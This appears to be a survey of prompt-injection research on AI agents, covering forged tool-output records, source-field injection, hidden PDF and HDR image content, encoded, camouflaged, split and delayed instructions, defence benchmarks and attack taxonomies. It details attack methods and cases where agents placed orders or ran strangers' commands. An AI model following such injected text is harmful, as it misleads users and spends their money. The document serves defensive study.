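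Here, the model is wrong about who wrote the text. This differs from a false account number on an invoice that the supplier really sent, where the model is right about the author but the account number is wrong.

The attack resembles SQL injection, but a database recognises only exact punctuation, so software can protect it by altering those characters in a visitor's input. A language model has to estimate where each record ends, and Choi and colleagues found that it often accepts imitation punctuation that a database would treat as plain text. They tested six models on 157 cases, each with a tool output and a question such as who sent an email or how many events are on a calendar. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's false answer. Most cases used JSON, a common format for records with named fields, and 45 used the lists of page elements that browser agents work from.

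| Model | JSON | Web page elements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |

The web format helped the attacker because browser agents don't alter punctuation in the text of a page, so the imitation can be exact. In JSON, where the tools do alter punctuation, complete fake records succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases, compared with only 12% to 20% for loose fake fields.

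The attack also worked on three browser-agent products, including Claude in Chrome. Choi and colleagues posted a review on a test shop's page that described a fake "Read More" button and gave it the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. When asked only to summarise the reviews, Claude in Chrome tried to click "Read More" and placed an order instead. It asked the user to approve the click first, but didn't show which button it would press. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gives page elements random identifiers, which an attacker can't predict.

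Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command because a comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer. They also merged malicious code after reading a forged tool-call record that made the code look harmless. Asking for approval did little to help because the agent's explanation repeated the false information.

The attacker has to know the format the agent uses. The researchers could often find it by reading public source code or watching the tool's output. When a company's servers assembled the records where the researchers couldn't see them, they had to extract the format from the model with jailbreaks, which may not always work.

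They tested GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo against 108 data-injection attacks of their own and 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction-injection attacks. The data attacks succeeded far more often than the instruction attacks, which succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence and between 0.0% and 0.7% across all the set-ups in the table.

| Added defence | How it works | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
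| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans inputs for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Asks a model whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomisation | Adds unpredictable tags to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Has a separate model read untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
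| Progent | Restricts tool calls by written policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence of untrusted data | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard flagged about a third of the instruction attacks but none of the data attacks, which contain nothing that looks like an instruction. AlignmentCheck had little to flag, since the agent was still doing the user's task. The strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

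The gap between 0.7% and 50% is partly due to comparing old attacks with new ones. The instruction attacks came with a public benchmark and weren't adapted to GPT-5.2, while the researchers wrote the data attacks for this test and knew the exact format. GPT-5.2 ignored nearly every familiar command but accepted half of the forged data, which fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models resist injections mostly by recognising kinds of attack they saw in training. Not every success is a harmful action, because the scoring also counts some wrong answers, such as a total that includes a fake transaction. The experiment, which used a single model, shows that protection against injected commands doesn't carry over to forged data, but not how the two kinds of attack would compare if attackers put equal effort into both.

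### When the attacker controls only the source field

Some systems label every piece of data with its source, and an outsider may be able to write that label. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, September 2026) studies this in a simulated power grid. A program tracks electricity demand in Germany and raises or lowers generation. After each step, a language model writes a one-sentence explanation of the program's decision for a human operator. The attacker controls only the text field that names the source of each demand reading, and can't change the readings or see the system prompt.

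The researchers put five kinds of text in this field and tested three models as the explainer.

| Text in the source field | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to repeat information from its prompt | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Gives the model a new role | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Imitates the expected data format to overwrite values | Failed | Failed | Failed |
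| Issues a direct instruction | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Tells the model to ignore earlier instructions | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |

These verdicts are shaky and come without success rates. In one place Raval and colleagues define success as working in a majority of attempts, but in another they report one trial per cell. They also acknowledge that their chart of the results disagrees with this table in places. The prompt template they print has no slot for the source field, so it isn't clear how the text reached the model. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both date from 2024, and they don't specify which version of Gemini they used.

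The program that adjusts generation isn't a language model and doesn't act on the explanations, so none of these attacks could change what it did. They could mislead the operator or put details such as assumptions about the grid's capacity into the explanation, though the attacker would still need a way to read them. To influence the program, an attacker would have to falsify the readings. In a separate test, Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to each of ten consecutive readings. This shifted the program's estimate of demand by up to 490 megawatts, and none of the 30 explanations written during those steps flagged a problem. However, the shift was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and they didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected it.

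Raval and colleagues call injection through the source field a hybrid of direct and indirect injection. They accept that it is formally indirect, because the model receives the field as data. But they consider it a step closer to a direct attack, because the text arrives through the system's own input pipeline, without a search or a website visit, and the attacker doesn't need to own a site or a document.

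This attacker isn't in the position of a direct attacker, who either is the user or gets the user to submit the attacker's words. Getting the text in may also be harder than in an ordinary indirect attack, because the attacker must register as a data supplier or break into one, whereas anyone can send an email. It is not unusual for outside text to arrive without a search, since an assistant that automatically processes each new email receives text the same way.

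The hybrid label fits better if it refers to where the software puts the field. An operator's template might paste the source name into the same message as the request for an explanation. The model would then receive an outsider's words as part of the user's message, much as it does when someone clicks a "Summarize with AI" link. The operator's template would have given the attacker the user's apparent authority without any additional write access. Passing the field to the model as a marked tool output would at least label it correctly.

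## How are injected instructions disguised?

An attacker may disguise an instruction to get it past the person using the agent, an injection detector, or the model's own learned tendency to ignore commands in outside text. A disguise that fools one of these may not fool the others. White text on a white page is invisible to a person, but a detector that reads the extracted text still receives it. An instruction written in the style of a financial report is visible to everyone but may still get past the detector.

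Attackers can also hide an attack from the user by hiding its result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the final reply, which is often all that a user reads. About 272,000 attempts against 13 models produced 8,648 successes. When the reply shows no sign of the attack, the injected text itself may need no disguise, for example because the user never opens the email that contains it.

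Suppose a prankster wants the invoice assistant to mention the weather whenever it reports a payment. The table shows five ways to disguise the instruction.

| Form of disguise | Weather example | Who is meant to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted from the person's view | A sentence that is in the invoice file but not on the visible page | The person |
| Encoded or translated | The same sentence in a code or in a language the user doesn't read | The person, and perhaps the detector |
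| Worded like the document | A remark that payment reports in this trade normally cover the weather | The detector and the agent |
| Split across inputs | Half of the request in one email and half in another | The detector and the agent |
| Waiting for a condition | A request to mention the weather the next time the user says thanks | The detector and the agent |

An attacker can combine these, for example by hiding a sentence that also waits for a condition.

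### Text that the page doesn't show

People see a document as it appears on screen, while an agent often receives text that other software has extracted from the file. A PDF stores the information for drawing the page separately from the information for extracting its text. This separation makes searching and screen readers possible, but the format doesn't require the displayed and extracted text to match.

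*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) defines agreement between what a person sees in a document and what a model receives from it. V(D) is the set of claims a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) is the set that the extraction software e passes to the model. The two agree when Xₑ(D) contains no important claim that is missing from V(D) or contradicts it, and leaves out no claim that would change the outcome of the task.

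Researchers found 25 ways to make the text a PDF displays differ from the text that software extracts, and sorted them into four groups. PDFs in the first group contain text that the page doesn't display. Those in the second show one set of words but declare another for extraction. The third group has columns that software reads in a different order from a person, and the fourth uses fonts that different programs decode differently. A filter that removes hidden text helps only with the first group, because everything on the page is visible in the other three.

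Liu and Ming tried these files on seven commercial AI services, and each service was affected by between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods. The software that read the PDF mattered more than the model, so the same model could receive different text through a company's website than through its API. The test files contained harmless false claims rather than commands, so the results show that hidden text reaches models but not that models follow hidden commands. But a false claim may be enough for an attack. For example, an invoice could show the supplier's real account number on the page and give the attacker's in the extracted text, and a user who checked the page would find nothing wrong.

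To use this disguise, an attacker must control the file itself. Someone who can only type into a comment box can't change how a PDF stores its text. Knowing which software will read the file also helps, though the attacker could guess.

Injection detectors usually run on extracted text, after the software has discarded its position, size and colour. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that this removes the evidence that a person couldn't see the text. They generated 29,322 PDFs, about a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a detector that received only the extracted text, missed many of the injected files. Their own detector, which also used the structure of the file, correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set in which every injected file had a harmless counterpart made from the same original.

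They acknowledge that this figure may not carry over to real documents. A much simpler model that used only the words scored perfectly on the held-out files but failed their checks for shortcuts, which suggests that the generated files contain clues that real attacks would lack.

Other formats can also hide instructions in text that the model reads but a person doesn't see. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes comments in an agent's skill files that are missing from the formatted version but present in the raw text the model receives. This attack works only if the attacker can edit the skill and the reviewer looks only at the formatted version. Web pages can hide text too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) covers injections on real sites, including whether a visitor could see them.

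### Images that look different to the agent

Many phones now save photos with a second rendition for high-dynamic-range (HDR) screens, which can show brighter highlights. Both renditions normally show the same scene. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) made files whose two renditions show different things. Software that prepares images for an agent often reads only the standard rendition, while a person with a suitable screen sees the HDR one.

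In one test, the user sees an image containing task information, such as a recipient's email address, and asks the agent to act on it, but the agent reads a different address in the same file. Five agents each attempted 120 of these tasks. Four, including Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, used the attacker's version every time, and DeepSeek's agent used it in 95% of cases.

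In another test, the user asked for an image suitable for a general audience. The agent saw a suitable image, but people with HDR screens would see sexual content. The attack succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases against four of the agents and in 32% against DeepSeek's, which often inspected the file's metadata. The extra checks slowed DeepSeek's agent, which averaged 7.8 minutes per run, compared with about one minute for the others.

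These rates are high even though the models are recent. In the address example, the agent does what the user asked with the address it can see, so training a model to ignore injected commands would help little. The same is true of agent data injection.

The attacker must supply the whole image file but doesn't need to query the agent. The disguise also depends on things the attacker can't control. Every service that handles the file must preserve both renditions, and the user's screen and viewing software must display the HDR one. On an ordinary screen, the user sees the same image as the agent and may notice the wrong address.

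Shen and colleagues compare the renditions with each other. Checking each one separately for harmful content isn't enough, because two renditions can show different email addresses that are each harmless on their own. The comparison flagged all 600 attack images and one of 134 genuine phone photos. When an attacker who knew about the check changed individual characters, one of 100 further cases got through.

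### Encoded and translated text

An attacker can write an instruction in a form that the model can read but a human reviewer or detector probably can't. This may take little more than translating it into a language the reviewer doesn't know. A coded instruction is harder to use because the agent has to notice the code and decipher it.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how much help models need to follow instructions written in invisible characters. Each test was a trivia question containing a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 replies, with and without a tool for running code, and with and without a system-prompt explanation of the encoding.

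Models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time when they had neither the tool nor an explanation. With the tool alone, they followed it 0% to 11% of the time. With both, the most susceptible models followed it in 98% to 100% of trials, typically after writing a short program to decode the characters. GPT-4o-mini rarely followed it under any conditions.

The highest rates therefore assume an attacker with far more access than a stranger who writes a web page. Graves suggests that someone who controls a tool description could supply the explanation there, but in the experiment it was in the system prompt. A detector could also find an explanation written in readable text. The hidden instructions were only to give a wrong trivia answer, so the results show that models can read this channel, but not that they would take a harmful action because of it.

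Milder forms of obscuring need no explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' banking tests, an obscured instruction worked better against Qwen3 14B than one placed in realistic content.

### Text worded like the rest of the document

Many injection detectors are trained on obvious examples, such as commands to ignore all earlier instructions. An attacker can instead present the goal as an expert's conclusion, using the vocabulary of the surrounding document. Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, calls this domain-camouflaged injection.

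The study, published in May 2026, used 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general questions. In each, an agent answered a question about a document of 200 to 400 words, and the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as a different recommendation on a share. Pai compared obvious commands with camouflaged passages with the same goals. The detector was a language model whose prompt included three examples of obvious injections and two clean documents.

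| | Llama 3.1 8B, obvious | Llama 3.1 8B, camouflaged | Gemini 2.0 Flash, obvious | Gemini 2.0 Flash, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the text | 93.8% | 9.7% | 100% | 55.6% |
| Agent gave the attacker's answer | 18.9% | 11.8% | 55.4% | 65.9% |

Camouflage made detection much less likely on both models, but it had opposite effects on the agents. The attack success rate fell on Llama and rose on Gemini. Evading a detector and persuading an agent are different things, and an attacker who faces a detector has to do both:

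P(success) = P(detector misses the text) × P(agent follows it | detector misses it)

Pai doesn't report the second factor. If the detector's verdict and the agent's response were independent, the overall success rate on Llama would be about 1.2% for obvious commands (0.062 × 0.189) and 10.7% for camouflaged ones (0.903 × 0.118). On Gemini, the rates would be zero and about 29%. Camouflage would thus help an attacker against a Llama agent with this detector, even though it would succeed less often than an obvious command without one.

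Raising the detector's sensitivity wouldn't help much. On Llama, it missed 122 passages and labeled 118 of them clean with high confidence. Adding one camouflaged example per domain to the prompt raised detection on Gemini from 54.8% to 90.4%, but on Llama only from 11.1% to 19.4%. Pai tried Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, which flagged none of the camouflaged passages. This is weak evidence about camouflage, because Llama Guard 3 looks for harmful content such as violence and caught only 11.1% of the obvious injections. Pai hadn't kept the original passages, so this test used stand-ins.

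It is unclear how much the attacker has to know. Under the threat model, the attacker knows the general domain but not the exact task or document. However, the language model that wrote the camouflaged passages was given the document and told to match its style. An attacker who had to guess what the document looked like might do worse.

The study is also small, and both models were more than a year old when it appeared. The agents had no tools to call, so a successful attack produced a wrong conclusion, not an unauthorised payment. It also isn't always obvious that the agent did anything wrong, because its prompt told it to base its answers only on the document, which contained the planted conclusion. Under the owner-authority rule from *METAPI*, such a passage is an injection if its author had no right to make the recommendation, but an agent that sees only the finished document can't tell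 who wrote each sentence.

### Rewriting the document before the agent reads it

If detectors miss camouflaged text, the operator could instead try to weaken its effect. A June 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026), tested three ways of doing this on the same 45 tasks. Spotlighting puts markers around the document to show that it is untrusted. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the document. Paraphrasing has another language model rewrite the document in neutral language before the agent sees it. The follow-up also tested two combinations and a newer safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, for a total of 3,510 trials.

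| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | 4.4% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Paraphrasing and spotlighting | 3.3% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

The figures are attack success rates for camouflaged passages, each from 90 trials (45 for Llama Guard 4). Paraphrasing was the only single defence that clearly helped on all three models, cutting attack success by 55% to 84%. According to Pai, this is because rewriting removes the authoritative tone and keeps the facts, whereas the other methods leave the passage unchanged. Financial documents remained the hardest to protect, and 13.3% of attacks on them still worked against Llama after paraphrasing.

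Haiku is the clearest example of camouflage deceiving an agent. Obvious commands never worked on it, even with no defence, but camouflaged ones worked 14.4% of the time. A model that has learned to ignore familiar commands may still accept the same conclusion when it seems to come from an expert.

The Gemini results no longer support that pattern. In the first study, camouflaged text succeeded more often than obvious commands on Gemini 2.0 Flash (65.9% to 55.4%). In the follow-up, with the same model and tasks, it succeeded less often (21.1% to 38.9%). The follow-up used new camouflaged passages and replaced the original 20 obvious commands with a single standard one. Pai doesn't reconcile the two results. Which kind of text works better on an agent seems to depend heavily on the particular passages, so neither study settles the question for Gemini.

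Paraphrasing also lost its advantage in Pai's next test, reported in *PARSE* (Pai, 2026), which used 122 excerpts from real documents, such as company filings, federal regulations and medical abstracts, with Haiku 4.5 as the agent. Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate only from 25.4% to 24.6%, a difference well within chance. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 91.8% to 82.8%, because it could remove details the agent needed. In one example, a sentence full of sales figures became a general remark about substantial growth.

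Pai attributes the difference to real documents being longer and denser, with facts and authoritative language closely mixed. Length probably isn't the main reason, because Pai cut every excerpt to at most 500 words, which is not much longer than the synthetic documents. The subjects and the model that wrote the attacks also changed between the tests. Language models wrote the tasks and malicious passages in the real-document test, and no person checked them. All three studies are Pai's, and nobody has independently replicated the first two.

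Paraphrasing would have a more basic limitation for the invoice assistant, because a good paraphrase has to keep the account number, even if it is false.

### Instructions in pieces

Payload splitting disguises an instruction by dividing it among several pieces of text. In an example from the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025), an applicant scatters parts of a request for a good evaluation through a CV, and a recruiter's agent puts them together when it summarises the document. The attacker needs write access to every place that holds a piece, and the agent must read all the pieces and have some reason to combine them.

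Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested how readily agents reassemble an instruction that has been split up. They divided each instruction into two fragments, placed them in a long stretch of unrelated text, and added a general cue to find and combine them. The cue couldn't mention the action or its target. They ran seven models on email, GitHub and Slack tasks, using 81 combinations of task and attacker goal for each.

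Instruction fragments that the researchers wrote in advance and never revised succeeded 5.1% of the time. When a language model revised the fragments and cue after watching what the agent did, the success rate rose to 61.4%. Complete instructions revised in the same way succeeded 32.8% of the time. The revised attack could take up to 129 runs of the target agent for each goal, and after every run the attacker saw the tool calls and the final state of the environment. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets none of this feedback.

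On the four models where the method had gained most, revised fragments succeeded 75.3% of the time with the surrounding filler text and never without it. Filler didn't help complete instructions, which succeeded 29.3% of the time without it and 25.3% with it. When Lee and colleagues removed fragments from attacks that had worked, the cue alone never succeeded, but the cue with one fragment succeeded in up to 29.3% of trials. Some fragments evidently conveyed most of the instruction by themselves.

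An existing search method that used complete instructions succeeded more often than the best version of the split attack on Ministral 3 14B (84.0% against 63.0%) and equally often on GPT-4.1. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted most attacks of either kind, and the split attack succeeded against it in at most 14.8% of cases.

In a further test, the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs, as they would if an attacker sent two emails. The attack still succeeded 40.7% to 47.6% of the time on average, depending on the amount of filler, though never against GPT-5.6 Luna. In this version, the researchers also helped the attack by repeating each fragment three times and adding an early note that encouraged the agent to remember related information.

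Attackers split an instruction mainly to get it past a detector that examines one piece at a time. These experiments measured whether agents act on the pieces, not whether detectors miss them. A user might also notice the attack, since agents completed only about half of their ordinary tasks during it.

### Instructions that wait

An attacker can also write an instruction that takes effect only when a condition is met later. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, compared 896 such instructions with versions that asked for the same action immediately. In the first of each test's two turns, the user made an ordinary request and the agent read a document containing the instruction. In the second, the user wrote something harmless that met the condition. An attack succeeded if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted in AgentDojo's simulated environments.

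| Model | Immediate instruction | Conditional instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The extra turn doesn't explain the difference, because the immediate instructions also had an extra turn and never succeeded during it. For most of the models, nearly all the successes of the conditional instructions came after the user met the condition. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. It often followed the instruction as soon as it read the document, so many of the successes against it were ordinary injections.

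The attacker can't see the conversation, so has to guess what the user will say. Polite closings such as "thanks" worked best, succeeding 59.6% of the time on Grok, compared with 19.3% for words about common tasks. Closings are easy to predict, and a user who is finishing a conversation may not be watching closely. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest attackers could also target a particular person, date or type of work, but didn't test those conditions.

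Injected instructions that take effect later can get past a defence that stops immediate ones. A version of Llama that Meta had trained to resist injections never followed the immediate instructions but carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones, always in the second turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues think this is because the injected text was by then part of the conversation history, which the model treats as more trustworthy than a newly retrieved document.

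They also tested nine products, including Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, by placing instructions in a software project's README file. Conditional instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, and immediate ones in at most 3%. Each product had only 30 trials, so the true rate behind the 43% figure could be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Several products ran small or fast models, so the results may not apply when those products run stronger ones.

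The instruction has to stay in the agent's context until the condition occurs. If the wait extends beyond one conversation, the agent has to save the instruction to memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes a version with four separate sessions. The attacker places one or two documents in a collection that the agent searches, and can't observe any of the sessions. In the first, the agent receives a request to look up compliance rules and save any it finds. Two unrelated sessions follow, and the agent acts on the saved rule in the fourth. The researchers clear the conversation after each session, so the instruction can persist only in memory. The attacker therefore depends on a request that gets the agent to save what it reads, much as companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons depend on a visitor's click.

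By the time an agent acts on a conditional instruction, the document that contained it may be far back in the context or gone from it, so the best time to catch the instruction is when it arrives. Existing detectors often missed these instructions, but Szczepaniak and colleagues found that the same detectors caught far more after training on examples. They don't claim that the improvement would hold against an attacker who knew how the detector worked and reworded the condition.

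## Are direct, metadata-borne and camouflaged three separate classes?

"Direct" and "metadata-borne" are names for a channel, the place where the attacker's text enters the context. "Camouflaged" is a name for a form, the way the text looks to a person, a detector or the model. A single piece of text enters through one channel, so it can't be both direct and metadata-borne, but it can be camouflaged in either case. With D, M and C for the three classes:

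D ∩ M = ∅, but D ∩ C ≠ ∅ and M ∩ C ≠ ∅

The classes overlap, and they don't cover every attack. When software loads a poisoned note from memory, the injection is indirect but doesn't arrive in a tool description or a tool output, so memory has its own row in the grid below. In every cell, the attacker wants the invoice assistant to send money to the attacker's account.

| Channel | Undisguised | Hidden or encoded | Worded like legitimate content |
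|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user pastes a stranger's email that openly orders a transfer | The pasted email contains an order that the user's mail program didn't display | The pasted email contains what looks like the supplier's notice of new bank details |
| Tool description | The PDF add-on's description openly orders a transfer | The order is in characters that the approval screen doesn't show | The description presents the attacker's account as part of a routine rule for checking invoices |
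| Tool output | An unrelated email in the search results openly orders a transfer | The order is in the invoice's extracted text but not on the page | The body of one email imitates a second email from the supplier |
| Memory | A saved note openly orders a transfer with every payment | The saved note is in a code that the user can't read | The saved note looks like the user's own record of the supplier's account |

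Each row is a part of the context that the attacker has to reach, and the columns differ in what the attacker has to know. An attack split into pieces can occupy two rows, for example with half of it in a tool description and half in an email.

Because the classes overlap, adding up their counts can count the same attack twice. If a company logs 10 direct, 20 metadata-borne and 15 camouflaged injections, it may have seen as few as 30 attacks, since every camouflaged injection also arrived through some channel and may already be logged as direct or metadata-borne.

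### The case for keeping three

A tidier scheme would label each attack separately by channel and form. The three classes are worth keeping only if each requires something of the attacker or the defender that the others don't.

In direct injection, the instruction carries the user's authority. An operator could in principle strip every instruction out of a web page, but not out of the user's message, because the assistant exists to follow the user's instructions. The defender has to decide which requests a user may make and, when an honest user passes on someone else's text, find out whether the user meant to make the requests it contains.

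Text from tools has no authority to direct the agent, but the agent needs that text to do its task. The defender has to let an invoice supply an account number without letting it choose the agent's actions. The attacker needs either a person to install a tool or an agent to open a document.

Metadata-borne injection is arguably two classes, though. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that keep information between requests, treats tool descriptions as a separate attack surface because they can bias the agent's plan before it has read any tool output. An agent that fixes its plan before opening the mailbox gains some protection from malicious emails, but it still reads the tool descriptions while planning. In the *MCPTox* experiments, commands written for tool outputs almost never worked when moved into descriptions. Defences should therefore be tested separately against attacks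 in tool descriptions and attacks in tool outputs.

Camouflage affects which safeguards a defender can rely on. An approval screen or an injection detector helps only if it receives the same text as the model and the reviewer or detector can recognise the attack. In Pai's first study, the detector on Llama caught nearly all the obvious injections but missed most of the camouflaged ones in the same kind of document. Both kinds of injection used the same channel, so a scheme based only on channels would put them in the same class.

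The three classes are a reasonable checklist for designing a defence, but anyone recording attacks would do better to note the channel and the form separately.

### What other schemes sort by

Researchers have mixed channel and form since the first work on indirect injection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) restates the injection methods that Greshake and colleagues listed in 2023, which include "active", "user-driven" and "hidden" injections. An active injection arrives in content that someone sends to the model, such as an email. In a user-driven injection, the attacker tricks the user into supplying the text. A hidden injection starts with a small instruction that gets the model to fetch a larger one, and an attacker could also send that small instruction by email.

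Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the two properties separately in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, sorting 37 attack papers collected up to October 2025 into direct, indirect and supply-chain vectors and recording the visibility of the attack text in another column. The supply-chain vector covers training data and the document collections that agents search. Poisoned training data isn't prompt injection as defined here, because it never enters the context, but documents from a searchable collection count as indirect injection. Tool descriptions have no obvious place in the survey, which divides an agent's inputs into prompts, tool observations and supply-chain data.

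The survey's idea of invisibility is also broader than camouflage. Wang and colleagues count the attack text as invisible in 27 of the 37 papers, but 11 of those 27 used automated search to produce strings with no evident meaning. A person looking at the page would see the string and probably wonder why it was there.

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) classifies attacks along three dimensions that it describes as independent: how the attack arrives, what kind of content carries it, and how it spreads or persists. Yet it lists invisible text and metadata fields together as ways of delivering an attack in a document, although invisible text is a form the instruction takes and a metadata field is a channel. An attacker could use both at once.

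Damianakis and Psounis leave the channel out on purpose. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers only how an attacker constructs the text. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. They find six such parts, each with its own class:

| Part of the text that the attacker changes | Class in PIAtlas |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation |
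| Its apparent source | Structural spoofing |
| How easily an inspector can read it | Obfuscation |
| The reason to comply | Social engineering |
| The situation or role in which the model judges the request | Scenario framing |
| The form of the response | Output coercion |

One attack can belong to several classes. For instance, an encoded instruction inside a fake system message combines obfuscation with structural spoofing. Damianakis and Psounis treat poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned memory as new channels for familiar constructions, so they give neither its own class.

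Damianakis and Psounis checked the six classes against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. None required a seventh class, which is decent evidence that the list of constructions is fairly complete. Of these categories, 779 matched at least one class. The other 709, nearly half, described something other than construction, such as the attacker's goal or the channel. Damianakis and Psounis also applied the classes to 13 publicly disclosed incidents and acknowledged that the decisive trick in many of them was the delivery.

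A scheme's purpose affects how it classifies attacks, as hidden text shows. PIAtlas treats an instruction in an HTML comment as a matter of delivery, since the model receives ordinary words, but treats invisible Unicode characters as obfuscation, since the model must interpret unusual characters. The two are no different to a person reviewing the page, and the grid above puts both under "hidden or encoded".

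*AttackEval* (2026) also classifies attacks without regard to channel. Its syntactic attacks alter the text's surface, its contextual attacks exploit the order in which a model processes text, and its semantic or social attacks exploit the model's alignment training.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in general. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge, much as a threat model does. For generative AI, it includes direct and indirect prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, misuse and the security of agents, but disguise isn't one of its main divisions.

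The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, puts prompt injection first in its latest list for language-model applications, released in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Damianakis and Psounis find that this entry mixes delivery, propagation and encoding. OWASP also has a list for agents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide by the software vendor Respan, the first list applies while the model is a component of an application, and the second applies once it has tools, memory and effects on other systems. The invoice assistant falls under both. An attack that poisons its memory is prompt injection on the first list, but the second has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning.

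### Nine dimensions of an attack

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang and colleagues classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it. The same sentence can therefore receive different labels if the user asks for something else or the operator changes which sources the system trusts. Each dimension of the classification has two categories. They included a dimension only if the others didn't already capture it and a change of category would affect which defences apply.

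| Dimension | First category | Second category | The second category in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted | Trusted | The false account number comes from a colleague's email address |
| Fragmentation | One payload | Several payloads | Two emails each contain part of the instruction |
| Presentation visibility | Visible | Hidden | The instruction is in the file but not on the page |
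| Instruction interpretability | Readable directly | Needs decoding or translation | The instruction is in a code |
| Conditionality | Unconditional | Conditional | The instruction applies only if the user asks to pay |
| Agent-state modification | No lasting change | Lasting change | The assistant saves a rule for future invoices |
| Topic relation | Off-topic | On-topic | The assistant reports the wrong total instead of advertising a product |
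| Intended effect | Changes the actions | Changes only arguments or content | The expected payment goes to another account |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts the task | Preserves the task | The supplier gets paid, and the attacker gets a copy of the invoice |

The labels for the last two dimensions and for agent-state modification describe what the attacker intends. An attack designed to leave the user's task intact keeps that label even if a weak model fails the task.

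This scheme spreads camouflage over several dimensions, mainly visibility, interpretability, fragmentation and conditionality, but has none for text worded to look legitimate. In their summary table, Chang and colleagues describe interpretability as whether an average person could recognise the text as an injection, but their full definition covers only whether a reviewer could understand what it requests. A polite notice of new bank details is easy to understand but hard to recognise as an attack, so it would get a different label under each version.

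The scheme doesn't record the channel either. The source label depends on the system's policy, so an email, a memory entry or a skill can be trusted or untrusted. A poisoned tool description and a poisoned email could therefore receive the same nine labels, even though text that works in one may fail in the other. Direct injection is out of scope because Chang and colleagues use the user's message to establish the task. The nine dimensions can add detail to the three classes but can't replace them.

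### Six public cases

Chang and colleagues applied the dimensions to six attacks that security researchers had demonstrated on real products.

| Dimension | GitHub issue | Skill with hidden text | Mac terminal leak | Claude computer use | Copilot memory | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Payloads | One | One | One | One | One | Several |
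| Visibility | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Interpretability | Direct | Direct | Direct | Needs decoding | Direct | Direct |
| Conditional | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lasting change to agent | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Topic | On | Off | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Effect | Actions | Actions | Content only | Actions | Content only | Actions |
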